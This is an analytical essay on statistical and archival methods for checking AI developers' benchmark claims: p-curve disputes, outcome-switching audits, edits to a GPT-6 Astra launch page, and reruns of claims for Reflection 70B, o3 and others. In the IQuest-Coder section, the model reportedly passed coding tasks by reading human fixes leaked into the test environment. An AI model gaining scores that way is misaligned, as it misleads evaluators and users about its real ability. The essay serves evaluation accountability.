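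In *Significance-chasing bias*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos use one term for unpublished failures, selective analysis and fabricated data. Their test cannot distinguish among these causes, even when it correctly detects too many significant results. It also doesn't measure how much the results are distorted. If 100 experiments each have 97% power and all of them are significant, the test flags them because the probability of that outcome is only about 0.05 (0.97¹⁰⁰), though perhaps only three failures are missing. Ioannidis and Trikalinos called their test exploratory and advised caution in using it.

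The psychologist Richard Morey raised a deeper objection in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (2015), a post on the BayesFactor blog. He argued that the formula for the expected number of significant results ignores how researchers decide when to stop. Suppose a laboratory runs experiments until its first failure and then publishes everything. Whenever it publishes five experiments, exactly four are significant, but with power 0.5 the formula predicts 2.5. Francis replied in the comments that the number of experiments varies under this stopping rule, and that the formula is correct on average over all such laboratories.

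Both have a point. In this example, the test would flag every honest laboratory that reached a seventh experiment, because the probability of six or more successes out of seven is only 0.06. But only one laboratory in 64 would get that far.

Critics also accused Francis of selective reporting. In *It Does Not Follow*, Simonsohn (2012) called his analyses "ironically biased by cherry picking". Francis acknowledged that all but one of his published investigations had found bias. He argued that each paper is a separate case, and that anyone can test the papers he left out because their results are public.

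Readers who see only the failures can't tell how many papers Francis tested, though he is right that his choice of targets doesn't make an honest paper more likely to fail. Suppose someone tests the 22 system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected, using a test that wrongly flags 10% of honest cards. If all 22 are honest, the chance that the test flags at least one is about 90%, and a critic who published only that result would appear to have found a dishonest card. Simonsohn (2013) argued in *It really just does not follow* that people who develop such tools should anticipate misuse and build in safeguards. One obvious safeguard is to choose the cards and comparisons before calculating anything, and then publish every result.

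### z-curve and studies of unequal power

Both tests are less reliable when power varies a lot between studies. The excess-significance test can raise a false alarm if it underestimates average power, as Replication Index explains. P-curve's online version also estimates average power, and its estimate can be far too high when studies vary this much. Replication Index reports that when psychologists repeated a large sample of published studies, 36% of the repetitions succeeded, whereas p-curve would have predicted 91%.

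Z-curve is a response to this problem. It converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors between the result and zero. It then fits a mixture of bell curves, cut off at the significance threshold, to the significant z-scores. The curves represent different levels of power, so the method doesn't have to assume that all studies are alike. It uses the fitted mixture to estimate how many of the published results would be significant again if the studies were repeated exactly, and what share of all the studies ever run, including unpublished ones, were significant.

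Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?*, by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who helped develop z-curve, gives a simulated example. Half of 1,000 significant results come from real effects, studied with 80% power, and the other half are flukes. A significant result takes about 1.25 studies to get when the effect is real and 20 when it isn't, so only about 9% of all the studies run were significant. Z-curve estimated this share at 11%, with an upper limit of 18%. Since every published result was significant, most of the studies must be missing. But even 1,000 results were not enough to rule out that all of them were flukes.

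### The dispute over p-curve

The developers of p-curve revised it in 2015, changing how it combines p-values and adding a second cut-off at 0.025. Morey and Davis-Stober (2025), in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, examined the mathematics of p-curve's tests and recommended that people stop using them.

One of their complaints is extreme sensitivity near the cut-off. The revised test divides each p-value by 0.05, as before, and then converts the answer into a z-score of its own. Negative scores count towards a real effect and positive ones count against it. Morey and Davis-Stober give an example with three studies, two of them very strong:

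| Original z-score | p-value | p-value divided by 0.05 | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00006 | 0.001 | −3.02 |
| 3.4 | 0.0007 | 0.013 | −2.21 |
| 1.964 | 0.0495 | 0.991 | +2.35 |
| 1.964 rounded to 1.96 | 0.049996 | 0.9999 | +3.76 |

With 1.964 for the third study, the combined p-value is 0.048, and p-curve shows evidence of a real effect. Rounding that value to 1.96 raises the combined p-value to 0.198, so p-curve no longer shows evidence of a real effect.

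Another complaint is that p-curve is *non-monotonic*, meaning that stronger evidence from one study can weaken the overall result. P-curve excludes a study with a p-value of 0.051. A slightly stronger study, at 0.049, is included, and because it is so close to the cut-off, it counts heavily against a real effect. The same problem occurs at the second cut-off, 0.025. Morey and Davis-Stober constructed a case in which the verdict changes five times as the evidence from two studies steadily increases.

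They also proved that the revised test is *inadmissible*, meaning that some other test has at least as much power in every situation and more in some. The loss of power is greatest when a few studies have strong effects and the rest have none.

In *P-curve works in practice*, Simonsohn (2025) largely concedes that p-curve can behave in these ways but argues that it rarely matters, because the critics' examples are extreme and unlikely. In his simulations of sets of about ten studies, lowering every p-value by 0.001 weakened the overall result at most 2.8% of the time. Adding a study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the power of p-curve by at most 5%, and a study with 35% power has about a one in 2,500 chance of producing a p-value that close to the cut-off. The online version of p-curve also shows how the result changes without the most extreme p-values, which would reveal the problem in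 the table above.

Simonsohn defends the inadmissible method as a deliberate choice. If one study has a p-value of 0.000001 and four others have 0.045, the original method gives a combined p-value of 0.012, and the revised one gives 0.68. He prefers the second result because a single extreme p-value may come from an error or fraud. In his simulations, the change reduced the test's power by at most 2%.

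They also disagree about the estimate of average power. Morey and Davis-Stober give an example in which the true average is 66% but p-curve's estimate approaches 87%, and adding more studies doesn't correct it. Simonsohn replies that he published a similar case years earlier, and that the error comes from a few studies with very high power rather than from variation in power itself. Comparisons with very high power are common in system cards, so the problem could still affect estimates based on them.

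Lakens (2025), in *Why we should stop using statistical techniques that have not been adequately vetted*, notes that psychologists had already shown that p-curve works badly when effects vary. He still opposes banning imperfect methods, because ignoring selective reporting doesn't work either. The choice of studies may matter even more. A p-curve analysis of 34 studies found no good evidence that expansive "power poses" affect people, but another analysis that added 21 studies to those 34 found clear evidence.

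Psychologists usually apply p-curve to sets of ten or more studies with exact statistics, and Simonsohn's defence is fairly convincing for such sets. It is weaker for a handful of comparisons a reader has reconstructed from rounded percentages.

### Why system cards are a poor fit

System cards print few p-values, so a reader usually has to calculate them. Rounding can get in the way. The summary table of the Fable 5.1 card gives only whole percentages for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the gap could be anything from 4 to 6 points and the p-value anything from 0.02 to 0.11. From that table alone, a reader can't tell whether the result belongs in a p-curve. Where the card omits the number of runs, as it does for GPT-5.6 Sol, no p-value is possible without guessing. (P-curve was also not strictly designed for differences between percentages, although Simonsohn and colleagues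 found in simulations that it copes tolerably well.)

A bigger problem is that the comparisons are not independent. Suppose a developer compares a new model with ten rivals on one test, and each comparison has power 0.5. If the comparisons were independent, all ten would be significant about one time in 1,000. But all ten use the same score for the new model. Power of 0.5 means the true gap is right at the threshold for significance, so a comparison is significant when luck helped the new model more than that rival. All ten are significant when luck helped the new model the most of the 11, which happens one time in 11 if the scores are equally precise.

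Results from different tests can also be correlated. A harness that happens to suit one developer's models can raise their scores on every test that uses it, and models tested on the same items tend to get the same ones wrong.

Large improvements between model generations make selective reporting harder to detect. Fable 5.1 beat Fable 5 by 13.8 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, about six standard errors by the simple formula. Suppose a developer runs 30 evaluations, finds gains of that size on 20 and no gain on the other ten, and publishes only the 20. Neither the p-curve nor the excess-significance test can detect the ten missing results. The p-curve will show strong evidence of real effects, because the 20 published gains are real. In the excess-significance test, power near 100% makes the expected number of significant results about 20 out of 20, which matches what the developer published.

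Developers also have no particular reason to aim for p-values just below 0.05. They want the highest score, and p-curve is poor at detecting that kind of selection. If someone runs ten independent analyses of a nonexistent effect and reports only the lowest p-value, that p-value will be significant about 40% of the time. About 56% of those significant p-values will be below 0.025, compared with 50% in a flat curve, so the selection makes the curve look slightly more like one from a real effect. Erdfelder and Heck (2019) likewise warn in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool* that nonexistent effects can produce such curves under some conditions.

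Morey's point about stopping also applies here. A developer may keep training a model until it beats its predecessor before releasing it. The model card will then show many wins over the predecessor, even if the developer publishes every test of the released model. On danger tests, developers prefer to find no effect, so a method that uses only significant results would miss the null results, which matter most.

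### What could be tested

Near-ties are more promising. A checker could collect results from many releases, comparing each new model with one rival chosen by a fixed rule, and count the narrow wins and losses, where the gap is within one standard error of zero. Most of these results are decided by chance, so honest reporting should produce nearly as many narrow losses as narrow wins. If developers drop the tests they narrowly lose, or rerun them until they win, there will be too many narrow wins.

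New models are better on average, so slightly more than half of the near-ties should be wins. Suppose the measured gaps average two standard errors in the new model's favour, with a standard deviation of three standard errors. About 55% of the near-ties should then be wins. Winning 70 out of 100 would be a clear anomaly, about three standard deviations above the expected number.

But only about one gap in five would be that narrow, so 100 near-ties would require nearly 500 comparisons. A card with 30 comparisons would have about six. A checker would have to pool many cards, probably from several developers, and an anomaly in the pooled results would be weak evidence about any one developer. The method would also miss a developer who always publishes the best of ten settings, because this raises all the gaps and doesn't create a surplus just above zero.

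To make such a test possible, developers would have to disclose:

- the number of successes, items and runs for both models in each comparison
- the standard error of the gap, allowing for shared items
- how they chose the benchmarks and rivals, and whether they did so before seeing the results
- which settings they tried and which tests they reran
- which tests they ran but left out of the card.

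The list of omitted tests would be the most useful of these because readers could see what was missing without doing much of the statistical analysis.

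## Third view: comparing reports with earlier plans and versions shows more

A drug trial can measure many things, such as whether patients live longer, feel better or spend less time in hospital. If researchers report only the measures that improved, a useless drug can look effective. Medicine's main defence is to make researchers record their *outcomes*, the things they will measure, in a public registry before the trial starts. The registry dates each entry, so anyone can later compare the plan with the paper. *Outcome switching* means reporting different measures from those fixed in advance, without saying so.

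AI developers have no such registry, but they do leave dated records of their earlier plans and publications. An audit of medical trials shows what outsiders can learn by comparing reports with earlier records, and how much work it takes.

### COMPare

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines under which a paper must report every outcome chosen in advance and declare any changes. The procedure had five steps:

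1. Find the outcomes fixed before the trial began. The team looked first for a protocol (the detailed plan of a trial) dated before the start. If there was none, they used the registry entry as it stood before the start.
2. Look for each of these outcomes in the paper and its appendices. The wording did not have to match.
3. List the outcomes that were missing, those that had moved between primary (the main ones) and secondary, and new ones that the authors had not described as new.
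4. Have a second researcher check the list and a senior academic repeat the matching.
5. Write to the journal, stating the discrepancies without any comment on the authors' motives.

Checking each trial took one to seven hours, though tools such as RegCheck, which uses language models for such comparisons, may now make this faster.

In the 67 trials, the authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. Fifty-eight of the trials needed a correction letter.

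| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, online |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* formally corrected one trial, and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another. No other formal corrections followed.

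The audit itself seems to have been accurate. Goldacre and colleagues posted all their coding sheets online, where the authors and editors could dispute them, and learned of only two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. (Their paper has a few slips of its own. It gives the number of published *Lancet* letters as 16 in two places and 15 in another, and only 16 fits the total of 23.)

### The editors' reply

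The editors of *Annals* answered that outcomes chosen in advance can turn out to be poor or wrong. Pre-specification, they wrote, "is not an altar at which to worship". This is a good reason to allow changes to a plan, since a trial can last for years and a better measure may appear in the meantime, but it doesn't justify leaving the changes undeclared. Goldacre and colleagues counted every openly declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it, and found that trialists had declared only 14% of their new outcomes. Goldacre's team also added two outcomes to their own study at the end and declared them.

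Some of the other replies were weaker. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, yet they had printed many unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that any interested reader could compare a paper with its protocol, but this takes several hours.

The editors had a stronger point about the registries, whose entries can be vague or out of date. If the plan is unclear, readers can't tell whether the paper departs from it. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol.

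A count of discrepancies also doesn't show whether the changes made the results look better. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 studies that compared people who did and did not receive a treatment, without assigning the treatment at random. All were registered within a month of their start date. Sixty had switched their primary outcomes, and only two of those explained why. In 57 studies, the results of the switched outcomes were available, so the direction of the switch could be assessed. In 44 of them, the switch favoured statistically significant results, for example by demoting a primary outcome that had shown no significant effect. If switches were equally likely to favour or disfavour significant results, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times.

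The same study confirms the editors' complaint about vague plans. Only 30 of the 124 registry entries fully specified the primary outcomes, including what the researchers would measure, when, and how they would summarise it.

### What could stand in for a registry

For danger tests, the nearest thing to a registered plan is a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Frameworks change too, and Anthropic handled one change well in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. It had rewritten its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, and it printed the old and new versions side by side so that readers could judge the change themselves. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers make weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of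 COVID-19. Under the new wording, the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. Requiring the model to substitute for experts makes the threshold harder to reach, while lowering the required damage makes it easier. Anthropic called the revision a clarification and said that its earlier conclusions would hold under either version.

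Frameworks rarely name a specific test and the score that would count as crossing the threshold, which was Mowshowitz's complaint about the biology results. This makes them more like the vague registry entries than the good ones.

The previous system card, for Opus 4.8, is more specific. It covers more than 40 tests of ordinary capabilities, from programming to organic chemistry, so it can serve as a plan for the later Fable 5.1 card, although Anthropic never intended it as one. Between the two cards, for example, Anthropic replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld-Verified with OSWorld 2.0, but kept ProgramBench and DRACO.

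Developers have good reasons to replace tests, mainly that models improve until the old tests are too easy. But a developer that tries several replacements and keeps the one that makes its model look best has the same freedom as a researcher who chooses which outcomes to report after the trial.

Launch announcements are much less useful as plans. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. Developers reported their own models' results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created.

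With so much turnover, a missing benchmark is weak evidence that a developer is hiding a bad score. The benchmark may have been too easy, too specialised or only a few weeks old. Baack and colleagues argue that the choice of benchmarks works mostly as marketing. The pattern fits their argument, but they didn't have the unpublished scores that would show what developers left out.

They also found that none of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety. But they had deliberately excluded model cards, where developers usually put safety results, so the finding shows what developers advertise rather than what they test. An auditor interested in safety tests should start with the model cards.

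Archived copies and changelogs (the dated lists of corrections that some developers add to their reports) show only changes made after publication. Outsiders can make archived copies without the developer's cooperation, and changelogs often give the reason for a change.

### An audit procedure

COMPare's method needs a few changes to work on system cards:

1. Choose the new report and the documents to compare it with before looking at the scores. These would normally be the latest safety framework, the card for the previous comparable model, and the first archived version of the new report.
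2. List every test and threshold in the older documents, with the benchmark version, number of items, harness, effort level and grader where the developer gives them.
3. Look for each one in the new report. Mark it as unchanged, altered or missing, and list the additions.
4. Record whether the developer declared each change where a reader of the report would see it. An answer to a journalist doesn't count.
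5. Classify each change as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the new model. A favourable change improves its result or worsens that of a model it is compared with. On danger tests, a lower score is the favourable one.
6. Have a second person repeat the last three steps independently, send the results to the developer, and publish the whole list, including the unfavourable and neutral changes.

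Missing tests are the hardest to classify because the direction depends on a score that no outsider has seen. Marking them "unknown" is better than assuming the worst.

An undeclared favourable change is a reason to ask the developer about it. A long run of them over several releases would be an anomaly, like the 44 switches out of 57. However, honest corrections also tend to be favourable, because most bugs in a harness make a model fail tasks it could have done, and fixing them raises its score. An even split would therefore not be a fair comparison. If developers declared each change and the reason for it, readers could separate these fixes from the rest.

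### The GPT-6 Astra launch

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 is a convenient case, because the Internet Archive saved several versions of it within hours. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and published it again later that afternoon. The company told Forlini that it could not disclose why, but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. (It had first blamed a software bug and then an internet outage.)

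Forlini compared the archived versions. The first, from 2:23 p.m., gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test of how often a model makes things up. The figure was the same at 3:11. By 5:20, when most people could finally open the page, it was 2%, and results on four other tests had changed. The table below adds the scores from a copy of OpenAI's page saved on 5 September. "Sol" is GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and the Claude models are Anthropic's.

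| Score | First version | Changed to | 5 September | Effect of the first change for Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | favourable |
| Sol, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | unfavourable |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% | favourable |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% | favourable |
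| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | favourable |
| Sol, ExploitBench (June–August) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | unfavourable |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | unfavourable |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | unfavourable |

Four changes were favourable and four unfavourable, which is less damning than the headline "OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics" suggests. But the two most striking changes were favourable. Astra's hallucination rate halved, and its lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics, the ability OpenAI stressed in its opening paragraph, doubled from 9.8 to 19.6 points.

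Neither of those changes lasted. The hallucination rate was back at 4.2% by the evening of 4 September. Forlini gave Fable 5.1's mathematics score as 83% that evening, but the next day's copy has the original 87.8%. The final table differs from the first only by 0.2 points for Astra on Terminal-Bench and by between one and two points for each of the two Claude models on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. The final page was therefore slightly less flattering to Astra than the first, but readers on launch evening saw the most flattering version.

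There were probably other edits. A blog post by the software company Vellum gives Astra 37.8% and Sol 28.7% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. A copy of OpenAI's page from 5 September has 37.1% and 32.3%, which cuts Astra's lead by almost half. Vellum more likely used an early version of the page than copied the numbers wrongly, because its HealthBench score for Fable 5.1 matches OpenAI's first version. A Japanese version of OpenAI's page saved on 10 September gives Claude Fable 5 90.2% in mathematics, up from 87.8% in the English copy five days earlier. Both differences are unfavourable to Astra, and OpenAI explains neither on the page.

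Some edits were neutral. OpenAI's opening text on 3 September offered Astra through its own service and Amazon's, and two days later the text also listed Microsoft's. An automatic comparison of the two versions would flag this edit along with changes to the scores, so a person has to read the changes.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of what the available models can do. Noise of that size is plausible, since Fable 5.1's drop from 87.8% to 78% is only four problems out of 41. But while noise can make two runs score differently, it doesn't explain why OpenAI published one score in the afternoon, another in the evening and then the first one again.

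Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the edits, since test details often keep changing until the last days before a launch. According to Forlini, separate teams at OpenAI calculate the scores and pass them to a central team, which makes mistakes easy. Reuel and Hardy, the Stanford researchers, pointed out that a developer can also quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores help its marketing. The archived copies fit honest correction and selective reporting about equally well and show no sign of fabrication.

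OpenAI eventually explained one of the scores on the page itself. ExploitBench (June–August) tests whether a model can exploit 20 recently discovered weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Sol's 5.5% is an artifact of a 300-turn limit that real customers would not face, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. But OpenAI had told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Both statements may be true, but the footnote suggests that readers should use 11.5%, while the statement to Forlini suggests 5.5%. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times Sol's score if readers use 5.5%, and a little over three times if they use 11.5%.

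In the audit, this footnote would count as a partial declaration, because it explains the two scores without mentioning that OpenAI had switched between them. The other changes in the table would count as undeclared. The copies from 5 and 10 September have no list of changes.

### Changelogs

Chen suggested that developers should state what has changed about a test whenever they revise its score. Anthropic already does something like this in its system cards. The card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, opens with a changelog whose only entry is from 3 June. In a section on teams of AI agents, Anthropic had replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) No score changed, but readers now know that the model could use far more computing than the original text implied. This declared change is probably unfavourable, since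 a result is less impressive if the model had unlimited tokens.

The comparison with the Astra page is a little unfair, because that page is a launch announcement, which is a form of advertising, and a system card is a technical document. OpenAI also declared its revisions to Astra's system card. But most people see the scores in the announcement, so it needs a changelog at least as much as the system card does.

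Developers write their own changelogs, so outsiders need archived copies to check that they are complete. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' published documents, has two versions of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, from 8 and 14 July. It reports 251 changed sentences, with most of the changes in spacing, punctuation and page breaks, and a new changelog for an update on 10 July. It found no apparent change to the safety findings. But the same page says that the two files cannot be compared as text, which makes that count doubtful, and an auditor would have to check the two versions by hand.

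Changelogs and public archives don't show changes made before publication. Forlini knew of one such change only because OpenAI had sent journalists a draft, in which Astra scored 98.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. The published score was 99.9%. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) gives a score of 62.7% with the test's own harness. If a developer chooses its most flattering settings before anyone sees a draft, there is no earlier version to compare.

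### Registering tests before a model exists

The remedy in medicine is to set the plan before collecting any data. This is difficult with AI models, because anyone with access to a model can try a test privately, adjust the test, and then register the version that worked.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this for researchers who use language models to classify data. The researcher develops the method on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The result that counts comes from the first qualifying model released after registration, so nobody outside the AI companies can have adjusted the method to suit that model.

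The registered plan must include the exact prompts, the settings, the rule for discarding unusable answers and the statistical test. The rule for choosing the model must be precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release. Otherwise the researcher could wait for a convenient model and declare the earlier ones ineligible.

Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days for 100 people and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was no more likely than the first to have fewer. The team used 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second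 day at least 53% of the time.

Most hacks failed on the next model released (17 of 23 in the first task and 32 of 44 in the second). The team also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

The thresholds behind these figures are low. A model guessing at random has about a 30% chance of picking the second day at least 53 times out of 100. In the results that Thomas and colleagues print, 44 of the 184 usable combinations in the diary task (24%) crossed the threshold. A hack carried over to the next model 27% of the time, so it did hardly better than a combination picked at random. Searching for a hack in advance therefore gained the researcher almost nothing, which is good news for the protocol. In the review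 task, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, but 26% of the hacks carried over, so hacks kept some of their advantage on the next model.

The protocol did not make real effects harder to find. When the team built a real difference into the food diaries, the next model detected it about as often as a second test of the same model did. The wait for the next release was also short, with a median of about ten days from a randomly chosen date.

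One objection is that a researcher could secretly register many plans and report the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry blocks near-duplicate plans and another eventually makes all plans public. Another is that the problem may fade as models improve, so researchers could wait and use a newer model. But four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one combination, and a researcher who had not committed to a plan would be free to search for that combination.

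A developer reporting on its own model, by contrast, can test the model for weeks before release. The protocol would work only if the developer registered its plan before those tests began, and the public can't see when that is. Naming the tests early could also tempt a developer to train the model for them. An outside evaluator has neither problem. It could register its tests, harness and number of runs today, run them on each developer's next model as soon as it is released, and publish every score.

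## Fourth view: only rerunning the tests shows whether a score is true

Suppose a model takes a test of 500 programming tasks, and someone has accidentally left the solutions to some of them on the test machine. The model finds them and passes 407 tasks. The developer reports 81.4%, which passes GRIM because 407 out of 500 is exactly 81.4%. Repeating the test 15 times would give a small standard error, since the solutions are there every time. The developer has left nothing out and kept to its plan, but the model is worse at programming than its score suggests.

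This is roughly what happened with the model IQuest-Coder in 2026, and is the best argument for the fourth view. Arithmetic checks can find mistakes made after the answers were marked, and pattern tests and comparisons with earlier plans can sometimes expose a biased choice of what to publish. But to find a leak like this one, someone has to examine the model's answers or rerun the test.

Outsiders with access to the model or the test also found most of the best-known discrepancies in AI scores.

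### GPT-4 and the bar exam (2023)

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said that the model's score of 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam was better than about 90% of test takers' scores. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, objected mainly to the comparison group. The 90th percentile matched results from the February exam in Illinois, which many people take because they failed the previous July. Tech Brew (2024) reports that GPT-4 was at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays when compared with everyone who took a recent July exam. Martínez put it at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time test takers.

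Martínez also reran the multiple-choice part and got the same score. The essay score was less well supported, because the original researchers had not used trained bar graders. Those researchers reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, but they had never published a percentile. Fast Company Middle East reports that Martínez suggested OpenAI may have calculated the percentile itself.

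This case supports the fourth view less than one might expect, because the rerun confirmed the part of the score it covered and the problem showed up in the exam's own statistics.

### Reflection 70B (2024)

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". It was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with some further training. Shumer released the weights, so anyone could test it. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Reflection did worse than the original Llama model.

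Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed up several models. He gave a few testers private access to a better version. Artificial Analysis got higher scores from it but could not confirm which model it was testing, according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024). The next weights that Shumer uploaded did worse than the private version. Users also found signs that the Reflection service sometimes passed their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

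A month later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem along with the data and the evaluation code. He had found a bug in the way the code handled responses from an outside service, which had inflated some scores, including those on two mathematics tests, MATH and GSM8K. VentureBeat (2024) gives both sets of figures:

| Test | Claimed | Corrected | Change (points) |
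|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary denied that the service had used Claude, though he could reproduce some of the behaviour that had made users suspicious. One critic on Reddit was unconvinced, pointing out that a month was long enough to train a new model that fitted the explanation. If Chaudhary's account is right, the bug was an honest error, but if the service did use Claude, some of the evidence for Reflection came from another company's model, which is much closer to fabrication. The reruns showed that the claimed scores were wrong but didn't settle whether the service had used Claude.

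GRIM would have been misleading here. Diamond, the commonly used version of GPQA, has 198 questions. Getting 109 right gives 55.1% and getting 110 right gives 55.6%, so a single run on Diamond can't produce 55.3%, though an average of two runs could. GRIM would therefore have flagged the GPQA score, which changed least, while the 79.7% on MATH would have passed if the test used all 5,000 problems.

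Simple arithmetic did reveal an inconsistency in the post-mortem. Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores, but Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, pointed out that Chaudhary's own figures showed at least four changes.

### o3 (2024–2025)

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed a model called o3 and said it could solve over 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model scored above about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. Noise can't plausibly explain the 15-point gap, because even if each score came from only 100 problems, the standard error of the difference would be about five points.

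BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* says the likely cause is that OpenAI got its figure from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the public one. OpenAI's research chief had mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings" during the announcement, and OpenAI had also published a lower score of 10% or less. Epoch also used an updated set of problems. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI replied that the company had optimised the released model for cost and usefulness.

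Nobody has shown that the 25% score was false. But it came from a system that customers could not use, and most people who heard the score had no reason to suspect this.

The same thing happened on an earlier version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did much worse than the December preview. Marcus, in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, reports 75% for the preview and 56% for the best stable result with a released model, which was o3 at medium effort. The comparison therefore isn't quite fair.

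In 2025, critics similarly accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

### IQuest-Coder (2026)

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix 500 real bugs in open-source programs. Early in 2026, IQuestLab claimed a score of 81.4% for IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat far larger ones. A developer who goes by Xeophon then found that the test environment contained each program's full history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had looked up human programmers' fixes in that history.

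IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, or 381 tasks solved instead of 407. aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* attributes the original, higher score to outdated copies of the test environment. The correction moved the model from four points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 77.2%, to one point behind.

IQuestLab had also published the records of what its model did during the test. A Hacker News commenter took this as a reason to assume an oversight, which seems right, since a deliberate cheater would have little reason to publish the evidence. The fault is also easy to prevent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes Epoch's own version of the test, which deletes all history after the bug report and blocks network access.

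An error-bar check on the original claim would have helped somewhat, though it could not have revealed the leak. By the simple formula, the four-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 was only about 1.6 standard errors, so a careful reader would not have treated it as established.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (2026)

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. On the same day ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, published ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with results from two harnesses:

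| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
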